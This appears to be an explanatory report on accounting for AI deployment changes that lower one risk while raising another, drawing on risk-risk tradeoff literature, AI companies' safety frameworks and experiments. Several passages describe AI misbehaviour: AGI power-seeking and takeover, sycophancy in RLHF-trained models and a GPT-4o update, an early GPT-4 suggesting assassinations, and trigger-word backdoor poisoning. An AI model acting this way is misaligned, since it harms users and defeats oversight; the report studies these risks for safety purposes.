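# Net-risk accounting for AI deployment changes that shift risk between categories

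## What a net-risk account records

Companies keep making deployment changes, which are alterations to a released AI system or its conditions of use. For example, they swap in a newer model, change what it refuses to do, restrict who may use it, or begin storing records of what users do with it. A change that lowers one kind of risk often raises another. Net-risk accounting means recording both the increases and the decreases, then asking whether they amount to a net change in risk.

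AI developers and regulators have no established method called net-risk accounting, though parts of one exist. Companies already assess their models' risks one kind at a time, and some researchers have measured how a safeguard against one risk changes other risks. Other fields have methods for combining risks into a total and rules that let a reduction in one place offset an increase elsewhere. These come from decision theory, nuclear, rail and road safety, and environmental law, and few people have tried them on AI.

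### Risks, categories and profiles

Safety engineers use the word "risk" more narrowly than most people do. ISO/IEC Guide 51, international guidance for writers of safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer this definition for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They chose it over that of the business standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities. Under that broader definition, a company could record extra revenue and extra casualties in the same account. An account based on Guide 51 records only harm, so somebody has to weigh the benefits of a change separately.

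The risk from a chatbot that can write convincing phishing emails depends on how often fraudsters succeed with them and how much their victims lose each time. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss in dollars a year. This figure is convenient, but it leaves out whether the losses are rare and large or frequent and small. An attack that costs $1 billion and happens once a century has an expected loss of $10 million a year, the same as frequent small frauds that total $10 million a year.

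A risk category is a class of harm that people assess together, such as cyber misuse, privacy loss or loss of control (an AI system acting beyond anyone's ability to stop or correct it). AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, which state the dangers the companies test for and how they will respond, give a fair idea of the usual categories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies typically monitored two to four of these domains: offensive cyber capability; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Only Google DeepMind covered all four. OpenAI divided the risks of autonomous AI more finely, listing autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) separately.

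A net-risk account can show only changes in the categories it includes. Privacy loss is not among those four domains, so a company that judged a change by them alone would not record a tripling in the number of users whose conversations leak. Privacy law may well cover the leak, but then different offices would hold the two halves of the account. Most companies in the review also did not explain why they left particular domains out.

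A risk profile is the list of risk levels, one for each category, before or after a change. For a coding assistant it might read "cyber misuse high, privacy loss low, loss of control low". Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, give the idea a mathematical form. They write the risk state of a language model M as a vector,

R(M) = [r₁, r₂, …, rₙ],

in which each rᵢ measures the model's vulnerability along one dimension. A defence d turns M into a new model, M_d, and for every dimension j that the defence did not target they compare rⱼ(M_d) with rⱼ(M). Their own vector has nine dimensions under the headings of safety, fairness and privacy. One is the share of harmful instructions that the model fails to refuse, another the share of harmless questions that it wrongly refuses, and toxicity is an average score from an automatic rater. They warn against comparing absolute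 scores across dimensions. A score of 0.1 for misuse means that one harmful instruction in ten gets through; a score of 0.1 for toxicity is a reading from a different instrument altogether.

These scores measure how a model behaves in a test. They don't account for how many people will ask or how severely anyone will be harmed, so they provide only part of what is needed to estimate risk as Guide 51 defines it. Some deployment changes would not affect the scores at all. For example, keeping logs doesn't change a model's answers, but it can affect both crime and privacy.

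A profile also needs a baseline against which to measure the risk after a change. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment), gives the example of workers who clean up toxic waste sites. The cleanup adds only the difference between the danger of that job and the danger of the work they would otherwise be doing. Similarly, suppose a company stops its model from answering questions about making a poison. If everyone who wanted the answer would have found it with a search engine anyway, the risk of poisoning hardly falls, even though misuse of the model drops to zero.

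### When lowering one risk raises another

A countervailing risk is one that rises because of a measure to reduce another risk, the target risk. Both terms come from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of American case studies in health and environmental policy. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) gives a British example of a bad exchange. After the epidemic of mad cow disease, regulators in England feared that surgical instruments might carry its human form from patient to patient. This was a statistical possibility that nobody had shown to be happening. The regulators replaced reusable instruments for tonsil operations with single-use ones. Several hundred cases of excess bleeding followed, and one patient died. The regulators reversed the decision in less than a year.

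AI safety research may have countervailing risks too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for fine-grained control of AI systems may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by people while lowering the risk of an AI takeover.

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the harm is the same as the target harm and whether the same people suffer it. The examples in the table come from *The low‐carbon risk society* (Sovacool, 2024), a study of the side effects of climate policy.

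| Type | Harm | People | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A ban on fungicides that may cause cancer lets fungi spread other cancer-causing compounds in food |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | The ban raises food prices, and consumers turn to cheap salty food that harms the heart |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A factory cuts toxic air emissions by producing hazardous waste, which endangers people near the landfill |
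| Risk transformation | Different | Different | The polluting factory closes to protect its neighbours, and its workers lose their jobs |

One paragraph of Sovacool's article swaps the definitions of substitution and transfer, but his examples use both terms correctly. Lofstedt and Schlag use "risk transfer" the same way his examples do, for a danger that strict rules in one country shift to another.

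An offset could occur if a company makes its chatbot refuse every question about drug doses in order to prevent overdoses. Some users who have already taken too much then get no advice on what to do, so the change causes some of the same harm it was meant to prevent. A filter against scam messages could cause a transfer if it works well in English and badly in other languages, because fraudsters switch languages and other people lose the money. A transformation could occur if a company hires staff to read conversations that its software flags as violent plots. Possible victims are safer, but the staff suffer psychological injury from the material.

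*Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (2025) gives an example of substitution. *AI thought partners* are systems that help professionals reason through a problem, and the paper points out that evaluating them well may require more data on the professionals, reducing their privacy. This is substitution because the professionals are also the people whom better testing protects. The same data can also expose the users whom the professionals serve. For those users the privacy loss is closer to a transformation, so a single measure can fall under both types.

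The labels also depend on how broadly one defines the harm. Lofstedt and Schlag describe the 1999 closure of a reactor at Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant, as a risk transfer. Renewable energy and energy saving replaced only 1 to 1.5 of the 4 terawatt-hours lost, and coal power, mostly from Denmark, filled most of the gap. If the harm is "damage from making electricity", the closure shifted the same harm and counts as a transfer. If the harm is a nuclear accident, carbon emissions and acid rain are different harms, and the closure counts as a substitution or a transformation.

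Graham and Wiener's "risk offset" is an unwanted side effect that reduces the benefit of a measure. This differs from an offset in environmental trading, which is the reduction that earns credit under a no-net-loss rule. Such a rule permits an increase in one place if reductions elsewhere at least match it.

The legal scholars Revesz and Livermore charged that proponents of this line of research hunted for countervailing risks and ignored the unplanned benefits of regulation, a complaint that Lofstedt and Schlag think partly fair. But Graham and Wiener wrote in 1995, as Wiener recalls in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020), that a full analysis should include co-benefits as well as countervailing harms. A net-risk account therefore has to list decreases outside the target category as well as increases, or its total will be biased against safety measures. It need not trace every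 side effect, though. Wiener would trace one only where the better decision is likely to justify the cost and delay of the analysis.

### Thirty days of agent logs

This example and its figures are invented. A developer runs an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks for users with tools such as a web browser. To detect misuse, the developer starts keeping the agent's logs for 30 days. This lets staff connect the steps of an attack that look harmless individually. But the logs also contain whatever users typed or opened, so someone who breaks into the log store can steal a month of that data.

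| Category | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse: expected losses a year | $40 million | $25 million | −$15 million |
| Privacy loss: expected exposed user records a year | 10,000 | 60,000 | +50,000 |
| Mass-casualty misuse: probability a year | not stated | not stated | −1 in a million (plausible range: a fall of 0 to 20 in a million) |

The baseline is the same service without the 30-day retention, and the 10,000 records in the "before" column are those that would leak anyway. The expected figure of 60,000 records a year is an average, which could come from a 1% yearly chance of a breach that exposes 6 million records or from many small leaks. The entry for mass-casualty misuse is the least certain of the three because the logs may make no difference to such an event, or may help twenty times as much as the central estimate.

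In Graham and Wiener's terms, the privacy loss is mostly a risk transformation, because potential victims of cyberattacks benefit while the agent's users bear a different harm, though some people belong to both groups. Ziosi and colleagues include agent activity logs among the sources of evidence for monitoring AI after release, and note that such practices may raise unresolved privacy concerns.

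### From a list of differences to one total

Written out, the change is a list of differences, one per category:

Δᵢ = rᵢ(after) − rᵢ(before)

For the logs, this gives Δ = (−$15 million, +50,000 records, −1 in a million). This list records all the estimates but does not yet give a net risk. Adding the entries as they stand is meaningless because the result depends on the units. With losses in dollars, −15,000,000 plus 50,000 is −14,950,000, and keeping logs looks like a great improvement. With the same losses in millions of dollars, −15 plus 50,000 is 49,985, and keeping logs looks like a disaster. The mass-casualty entry, at 0.000001, is negligible in both sums.

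Net risk is the single total left after increases in some categories are offset against decreases in others, and it can be calculated only if they share a scale. Airbags are an easy case because every entry is a death. Wiener's 1998 article cites US government figures showing that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The net savings are 1,481 and 132 lives, although the second figure doesn't show that the people killed were children. Wiener says regulators should aim to make this kind of difference, target risk reduced minus countervailing risk created, as large as possible.

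Where the units differ, the sum needs weights:

net risk change = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃

Each weight wᵢ converts its category's unit into a common one. The ratio between two weights is an exchange rate, meaning how much of one harm counts as equal to one unit of another, such as a sum of money per exposed record. This rate is a judgement about how bad the harms are, so measuring leaks or losses cannot supply it. Some pairs of harms may have no right rate, and then two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

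A change can be judged without weighting the categories if it makes none worse and at least one better. Decision theorists call this dominance. Wiener's "risk-superior moves", which reduce several risks together, have the same advantage. Moving children to the back seat and fitting airbags that adjust to the occupant was such a move. Keeping the logs doesn't qualify, because it increases the number of exposed records.

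Even a simple sum assumes that the entries do not interact. In his 2020 essay, Wiener cautions that the joint effect of several hazards need not equal the sum of their separate effects. If the developer introduced stricter refusals along with the logs, it would have to estimate the profile with both in place, because the refusals might already stop some of the attacks that the logs would catch. Wiener also lists ways in which people find risks hard to compare, including timing, uncertainty, type of impact and fairness of distribution. Recording these attributes beside each difference lets readers see what a total would leave out.

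Ziosi and colleagues write that overall risk acceptance "remains underdeveloped" in frontier AI. They say developers decide on individual risks but leave the criteria for accepting the total risk unstated or implicit.

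## How changes to AI deployments move risk between categories

A deployment change that reduces one risk can increase another. A safeguard may collect data that somebody can steal. Limits on access can keep a tool from defenders as well as attackers. A model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to a criminal, and training a model to fix one fault can change its other behavior. Researchers have measured this last effect in experiments, but the other three claims rest mostly on argument.

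### Safeguards that collect or reveal data

Identity checks raise the same problem as the 30-day agent logs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company takes passport scans from 10,000 new customers a month and keeps each scan for a year. After the first year, it holds 120,000 scans. If the yearly chance that someone steals them all is 1%, the expected loss is 1,200 scans a year. Deleting each scan after a month would cut that to 100, but investigators could no longer identify a customer whose misuse came to light in the third month. The expected number of stolen scans grows in proportion to the retention period, while the benefit to investigators stops growing once that period exceeds the longest time misuse takes to come to light.

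In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung look for "uniform improvements", social measures that lower either the risk of an AI takeover or the risk of catastrophic misuse without raising the other. Their candidates include know-your-customer rules, which would require companies that sell computing power to check who is buying it. In an account with only those two categories, such a rule may well dominate having no rule. The rule no longer dominates once the account includes privacy loss, because it creates records of who the buyers are.

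Some safeguards reveal data instead of collecting it. A bank that tells a rejected applicant which facts counted against her makes discrimination easier to spot. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed studies of such explanations, and several of those studies found that the explanations also leak information about the people whose records trained the model. An outsider can more easily learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data and, in some cases, reconstruct the record.

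### Limits on access

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and classed it as its first model to cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Everyone else gets a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

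In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a hospital's software can use it to break in or can repair it, so an AI model's refusals hinder the hospital's own technicians as well as attackers. The net effect depends on what other tools attackers can get. If attackers already have a comparable tool, the refusals mainly hinder defenders, but otherwise they probably hinder attackers more. Developers can reduce the loss to defenders by giving full access to well-chosen testers, such as the maintainers of a widely used program, whose repairs benefit everyone who installs them. Any attacks that succeed because defenders lacked the tool would be a risk offset in Graham and Wiener's sense. Finding out which effect is larger would require data on attacks and repairs with and without the restriction.

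Restricted access also leaves a few people in control of a powerful system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss this problem in connection with open release, where a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can run and modify it. Open release gives more people a chance to misuse the model and makes it harder to ensure that they run it safely. Keeping the weights private hampers independent safety researchers and concentrates power, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse. They expect the risks to trade off against each other in some realistic situations, but they do not estimate either one.

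*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends limiting the open release of the most powerful models and strongly securing their weights so that reckless actors can't steal them. Restricting release without securing the weights could shift the risk somewhere worse, since whoever stole them would have as much control over the model as the developer.

### Whether better alignment raises misuse risk

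An AI system is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that aligning AI systems in this sense may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. They assume that AGI has a realistic chance of arriving soon and that it will pursue goals.

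An AGI whose goals differ from those its designers intended has a reason to seek power and resources, because they help with almost any goal. If it is sufficiently capable, it could take control from humanity. If alignment succeeds, the AGI does what some group of people wants, and those people gain whatever power it has. If many people have access to the AGI, any one of them could try to use it against the rest.

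Reducing the risk of misalignment raises the risk of deliberate misuse, because a long plan requires a system that reliably follows orders. A would-be dictator can do little with a system that won't obey him, so misalignment gives some protection against deliberate misuse, and alignment removes it.

Sharadin objects to the takeover half of the argument on the grounds that extreme power need not serve a goal better than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. The argument's proponents reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure" sets no point at which further resources stop helping. Another objection is that an AGI might act on a collection of learned habits rather than pursue a single goal to the limit. The proponents answer that these habits could still include seeking power, but concede that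 such systems may be less inclined to seek extreme power. They call the argument credible on current research but don't claim to have established it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also deny that the tradeoff is inevitable. Friederich had argued that it follows from the definition of alignment, because a fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. They reply that alignment is always with some group. An AGI aligned with a company's directors gives no weight to anyone else's aims, but if the group includes every being whose interests count morally, none of those interests are ignored. Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power and still too unreliable to carry out a tyrant's plan, although they warn that partial alignment could also combine both dangers.

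Another way out depends on how the system responds when people change their minds. A "statically" aligned system has goals that match what people want now, while a "dynamically" aligned system updates its goals as those wants change. A statically aligned system is harder to use for a long series of plans, but it may become misaligned as people's wants change. Which kind today's training produces remains an open question.

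These escapes exist in principle, but in practice, as they acknowledge, people who can retrain a system can align it with a different group, so a broad and generous choice of whose interests count may not last. Their judgements about particular lines of research are therefore less hopeful.

| Line of research | What it does | Why misuse risk may or may not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people, or another AI, prefer | May rise: help and honest information also serve malicious users, though training to refuse works against this |
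| Representation engineering | Alters a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest | May rise: the same technique can make it less honest |
| Corrigibility | Keeps a system open to correction by people | May rise: people who can correct it can also redirect it |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct route to a rise |

Learning from feedback includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they like, and constitutional AI, in which another model gives the feedback. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged in 2022 that the method makes harmful systems easier to train. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness and on AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it tries to subvert its overseers.

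They measured none of this, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They also don't conclude that developers should give up on alignment. Even if alignment always raised misuse risk, the reduction in takeover risk might outweigh that increase.

The best reply comes from Guest and colleagues, who defined alignment two years earlier as acting in the way that the *developer* intended. If a developer doesn't want its chatbot to help build a biological weapon, a better-aligned chatbot is more likely to refuse. Under this definition, alignment reduces misuse by users, but it doesn't solve what they call the "bad principal problem", where the person or organisation that the system obeys has bad intentions.

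They also describe how OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. A tester who tried the model between the two stages said it did its best to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. OpenAI never intended to release that version. One tester's account isn't enough to estimate how often the model gave such answers, but it suggests that the first stage raised misuse risk and the second lowered it.

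Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an aligned model with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare it with a model that has had no alignment training and is too erratic to be very useful, so alignment appears to raise misuse risk. For most deployment changes, a better comparison is a model that is already helpful, since AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models useful whatever safety researchers do. Compared with that model, one with more training to refuse dangerous requests should be misused less by its users. This argument is weaker for misuse by the developer, or by someone who takes over the developer's system, where a tradeoff between misalignment and misuse remains plausible.

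Guest and colleagues identify another way in which alignment can backfire, the "dangerous valley". Suppose a release would earn its developer $10 million and cause $100 million of harm, of which the developer would have to pay a fifth. The developer would lose $10 million overall and keeps the system back. Better alignment then cuts the harm to $40 million. The developer's share falls to $8 million, the release becomes profitable, and the public suffers $40 million of harm that it would otherwise have avoided. The safeguard made the system safer and the world less safe, because it changed the decision to deploy. (The figures are invented and ignore any benefit to users.)

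### What training against one fault does to others

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured how RLHF changed five kinds of behaviour in four language models. The models had between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Li and colleagues trained them on about 100,000 examples from a public dataset in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, and then learned from the comparisons by one of two common algorithms. The researchers tested the models before this training and after each stage.

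| Behaviour | Test | Average change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Does the model recognise 983 wrongful acts as wrong? | 31% better |
| Toxicity | How offensive is the worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence opening? | No clear change |
| Stereotypical bias | Does the model agree with 1,152 prejudiced statements? | 150% worse |
| Truthfulness | Does it choose the true answer to 817 multiple-choice questions? | 25% worse |
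| Privacy | Does it reveal details that a user has just asked it to keep private? | 12% worse |

The percentages are relative changes. For example, the share of wrongful acts that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to about 39%, a 31% improvement. Most of the rise in bias came from the imitation stage, and most of the rise in privacy leaks came from the comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness made the models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users.

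That explanation may also account for some of the ethics gain. Every act in the ethics test was wrong, so "yes, this is immoral" was always the right answer, while in the bias test "yes, I agree" was always the bad answer. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would look more ethical in the first test and more prejudiced in the second. Including some harmless acts in the ethics test would have separated moral judgement from agreeableness. Without them, an account that records the ethics gain and the bias loss as two findings might be counting the same change in behaviour twice.

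Few developers could test every safeguard against every risk, so it would help to predict where side effects will appear. Duddu and colleagues tried to do this in 2023 for machine-learning classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. They conjectured that side effects come from changes in overfitting (doing better on the training data than on new data) and memorisation (depending on particular training records). They listed factors that influence either one, such as model size, and used published studies to record whether each factor rises or falls with the effectiveness of a defence and with exposure to a risk. They predict that the defence will make the risk worse if a factor moves in the same direction in both cases, and reduce it if the directions differ.

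Adversarial training shows how much judgement the method needs. This defence trains a model on deliberately distorted inputs so that small distortions no longer fool it. The studies in the survey found that it also makes it easier to work out whether someone's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. In Duddu and colleagues' tables, the defence and this risk share six factors, of which four imply that the risk will fall and two that it will rise. The method gets the right answer only if an expert gives most weight to one of those two, the difference between how a model treats records it has trained on and records it has not. Duddu and colleagues tell users to let the dominant factor decide when the factors conflict, and they report that the method agrees with published results in most cases.

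Their survey also found that adversarial training makes training data easier to reconstruct and widens differences in accuracy between groups. Removing unusual records from the training data, a defence against tampering, exposes other records to membership inference.

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) built software for testing defences against risks they were not designed for. They used it on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, which they trained to classify short texts by sentiment. In some runs they "poisoned" the training data with doctored examples, so that a trigger word would make the model give an answer chosen by the attacker. They then added differential privacy, a defence not designed to stop poisoning. It limits how much any single record can influence the model and adds noise, so that outsiders learn little about the people in the data. A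 smaller value of its parameter ε means stronger privacy.

| Poisoned records, out of 67,349 | Attack success, no defence | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | Over 99.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The privacy defence almost eliminated the attack with 67 poisoned records but made almost no difference with 3,367. Limiting the influence of each record does little against thousands that all push the same way. The theoretical guarantee also weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. Under differential privacy, an attacker who wants to cut the distance to his goal by a factor of τ must alter at least (1/ε) log τ records. For a thousandfold cut at ε = 1, this minimum is only seven records, so the defence protected against 67 far better than the bound guarantees.

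The privacy defence also reduced accuracy, by up to 7.6 percentage points at ε = 1 and 2 points at ε = 8. Whether the defence is worth this loss depends on how many records an attacker is likely to control, and testing a single level of poisoning would have given a misleading answer. Earlier studies on smaller models had disagreed about whether differential privacy helps or hurts against poisoning. Waheed and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer the direction or size of the effect from a single study.

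Some of their other results were inconclusive. They tested whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer a person's race or sex from a model's outputs, a combination that the 2023 survey had listed as unexplored. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose by about two percentage points, less than the five they treat as significant. On photographs of faces, accuracy in inferring race rose from 67% to 72% at one training strength but was only 68% at the highest, with wide margins of error.

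They also looked at theft by imitation, in which a thief trains a copy on a model's answers. As adversarial training on the face data grew stronger, the copy's agreement with the original rose from 88% to nearly 100%, but the proportion of matching answers that were correct fell from 84% to 66%. Because the original was getting worse, a table that recorded only the agreement would overstate the thief's gain.

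### Updates to models already in use

Such changes often reach users as updates to a model they already depend on. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, presents research by The Future Society, a civil society organisation, on 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. The organisation judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk through new features, greater capability or wider deployment. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm from general-purpose models on which many people and services depend. Only 4.8% of the updates focused on safety and security.

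The 61.1% is the share of updates that might raise risk. The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and matched each type with sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. This matching doesn't show whether risk rose after a particular update, or by how much, and it leaves out possible decreases elsewhere. For example, the study includes Mistral's addition of web search to its assistant, Le Chat, which might reduce outdated answers but also expose the assistant to malicious web pages. The researchers did measure capability, and found that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% better at mathematical reasoning than at their first release.

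OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, and later withdrew it. When a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening, it replied that it was proud of them. This resembles the over-agreeable behaviour that Li and colleagues suspected in their small models, but in a product with a vast number of users. Reports of such exchanges are enough to show that the behaviour changed, but not how many people were harmed.

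The post recommends assessing risk comprehensively for updates that add capabilities or features, treating minor updates more lightly, and encouraging safety improvements. The first two recommendations fit the evidence reasonably well. Lighter checks for safety improvements would be harder to defend. Li and colleagues studied training on data meant to make models more helpful and less harmful, and found that the models' agreement with prejudiced statements more than doubled. A developer who tested only for the intended improvement would have missed this increase.

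## Judging each risk category separately

A developer can judge some deployment changes without converting different kinds of harm to a common scale and adding them up. It compares each category of risk before and after the change, and checks either whether any risk has risen or whether any has passed a limit. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on limits, though they state them loosely. The result can depend on how a company divides risks into categories.

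### Dominance

Let r₁, …, rₙ be the risk levels before a change and r′₁, …, r′ₙ the levels after it, with lower numbers meaning less risk. The new profile dominates the old one if

r′ᵢ ≤ rᵢ for every category i, and r′ⱼ < rⱼ for at least one category j.

Each comparison stays within one category, so the company only needs to rank levels of risk within that category. It can rate cyber misuse as low, medium or high and measure privacy loss by the number of exposed records, because it never has to compare the two scales.

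Dominance also determines the sign of the weighted sum w₁Δ₁ + … + wₙΔₙ before the weights are chosen. If at least one difference is negative and none is positive, the sum is negative for every set of positive weights, so the change is an improvement at any exchange rate between categories. If some differences are positive and others negative, the sum can be positive or negative, depending on which category is given a large enough weight.

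Dominance can't determine whether to keep 30 days of agent logs, because keeping them lowers cyber losses but exposes more user records. It does show that the developer would have to prevent the added exposure. If better encryption kept the expected exposure at 10,000 records, keeping the logs would dominate not keeping them.

A coarse scale can make a change look dominant when it isn't. Suppose the company labels any exposure below 100,000 records a year "low". Privacy loss is then "low" with or without the logs, even though the logs expose 50,000 more records. If the label for cyber misuse drops from "high" to "medium", the logs seem to dominate.

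Dominance also becomes rarer as the number of categories grows. If each risk were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, a change would lower all of them one time in eight with three categories and about one time in a thousand with ten. Real changes don't follow this pattern, and many leave most risks alone. Still, the training that Li and colleagues studied improved one of their five measures and worsened three, so dominance could not have ranked the trained model against the original.

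### A ceiling for each category

A less demanding rule sets a limit Lᵢ for each category and allows any change that leaves

r′ᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every category i.

Under this rule, a risk may rise as long as it stays within its limit. Keeping the logs raises the expected number of exposed records from 10,000 to 60,000 a year. The developer may therefore keep them if the privacy limit is 100,000 records a year, but not if it is 50,000. If the limit is 5,000, the service was already in breach before anyone proposed the logs.

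An option that meets one limit may still break another. Suppose the company accepts at most $30 million a year in expected cyber losses and 50,000 exposed records. Expected cyber losses are $40 million without the logs, and 60,000 records are exposed with them, so the developer has to look for a third option. If the extra exposure grows in proportion to the retention period, keeping logs for 24 days instead of 30 would bring the total to exactly 50,000 records. The developer would then have to check whether 24 days of logs still keep expected cyber losses within $30 million.

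Checking risks against ceilings requires more information than testing for dominance, which requires only the direction of each change. The log example doesn't include the level of mass-casualty misuse risk before or after the change. If that risk was within its ceiling before, it remains so after falling, but confirming that it was within the ceiling requires an estimate of its level.

The ceiling rule has two odd results. It allows a change that makes one risk worse and improves nothing, if that risk was well below its limit. It can also forbid a pure improvement, such as cutting a service's expected cyber losses from $100 million to $60 million when the limit is $30 million. A developer can avoid both results by rejecting any change that another available option dominates, and by allowing changes that reduce the excess risk of a service that is over its limit while it works towards compliance.

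### The limits in AI companies' frameworks

Current frameworks set thresholds by category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them for capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, "tracked" levels in some domains for harm that is significant but less than severe. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes threat scenarios that could produce them, such as an automated attack on a company's network. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to set their own criteria.

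| Framework | Categories with thresholds | Treatment of total risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Refers to "overall risk" in a clause on relaxing safeguards, without a way to calculate it |
| Google, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | None: a separate decision for each capability level |
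| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | In effect, the level of the worst threat scenario |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control; other systemic risks that a company identifies | Requires a judgement on overall systemic risk, without a formula |

A developer may still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may release such a model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. The actual limit applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, and OpenAI does not quantify it. Google likewise requires mitigations to bring the remaining risk to "an acceptable level".

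Meta is more specific in places. It rates a model "moderate or lower" for two of its three cyber outcomes if the model succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each challenge. A model that does better counts as "high" until Meta has tested it on harder challenges. Meta's example of acceptable biological safeguards requires safe responses or refusals to at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and to 40% when testers use typical methods of getting round refusals. These figures are easy to check, but they don't measure how many attacks a year would result from the unsafe answers a model still gives.

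*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the largest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. Companies have few good examples of this to copy from each other, since one that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 51% overall but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes risk tolerance.

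Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company may behave more or less carefully than its score suggests. Google published the current version of its commitments after they had finished, but it still contains the wording they criticised, such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. They point out that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't tell when that tolerance has loosened.

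Developers' treatment of total risk is even weaker. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers leave their criteria for accepting it unstated or implicit. They place the setting of these criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before any risk analysis. A company that waits for the results can choose a definition of "overall risk" under which its model passes.

Meta rates a model as high-risk if deployment could substantially contribute to *any* of its twelve threat scenarios. Although Meta writes of "overall risk" and of aggregating its assessments, this rule amounts to taking the maximum. A model that could contribute to one scenario gets the same rating as a model that could contribute to all twelve.

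Measure 4.1 of the EU Code goes further by requiring a company to explain how it decides whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. For the four risks that the Code names, the company must define measurable tiers. Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Code prescribes no method for judging the overall risk, so a company could presumably declare it acceptable whenever each individual risk is, in which case the requirement would amount to a separate limit on each risk.

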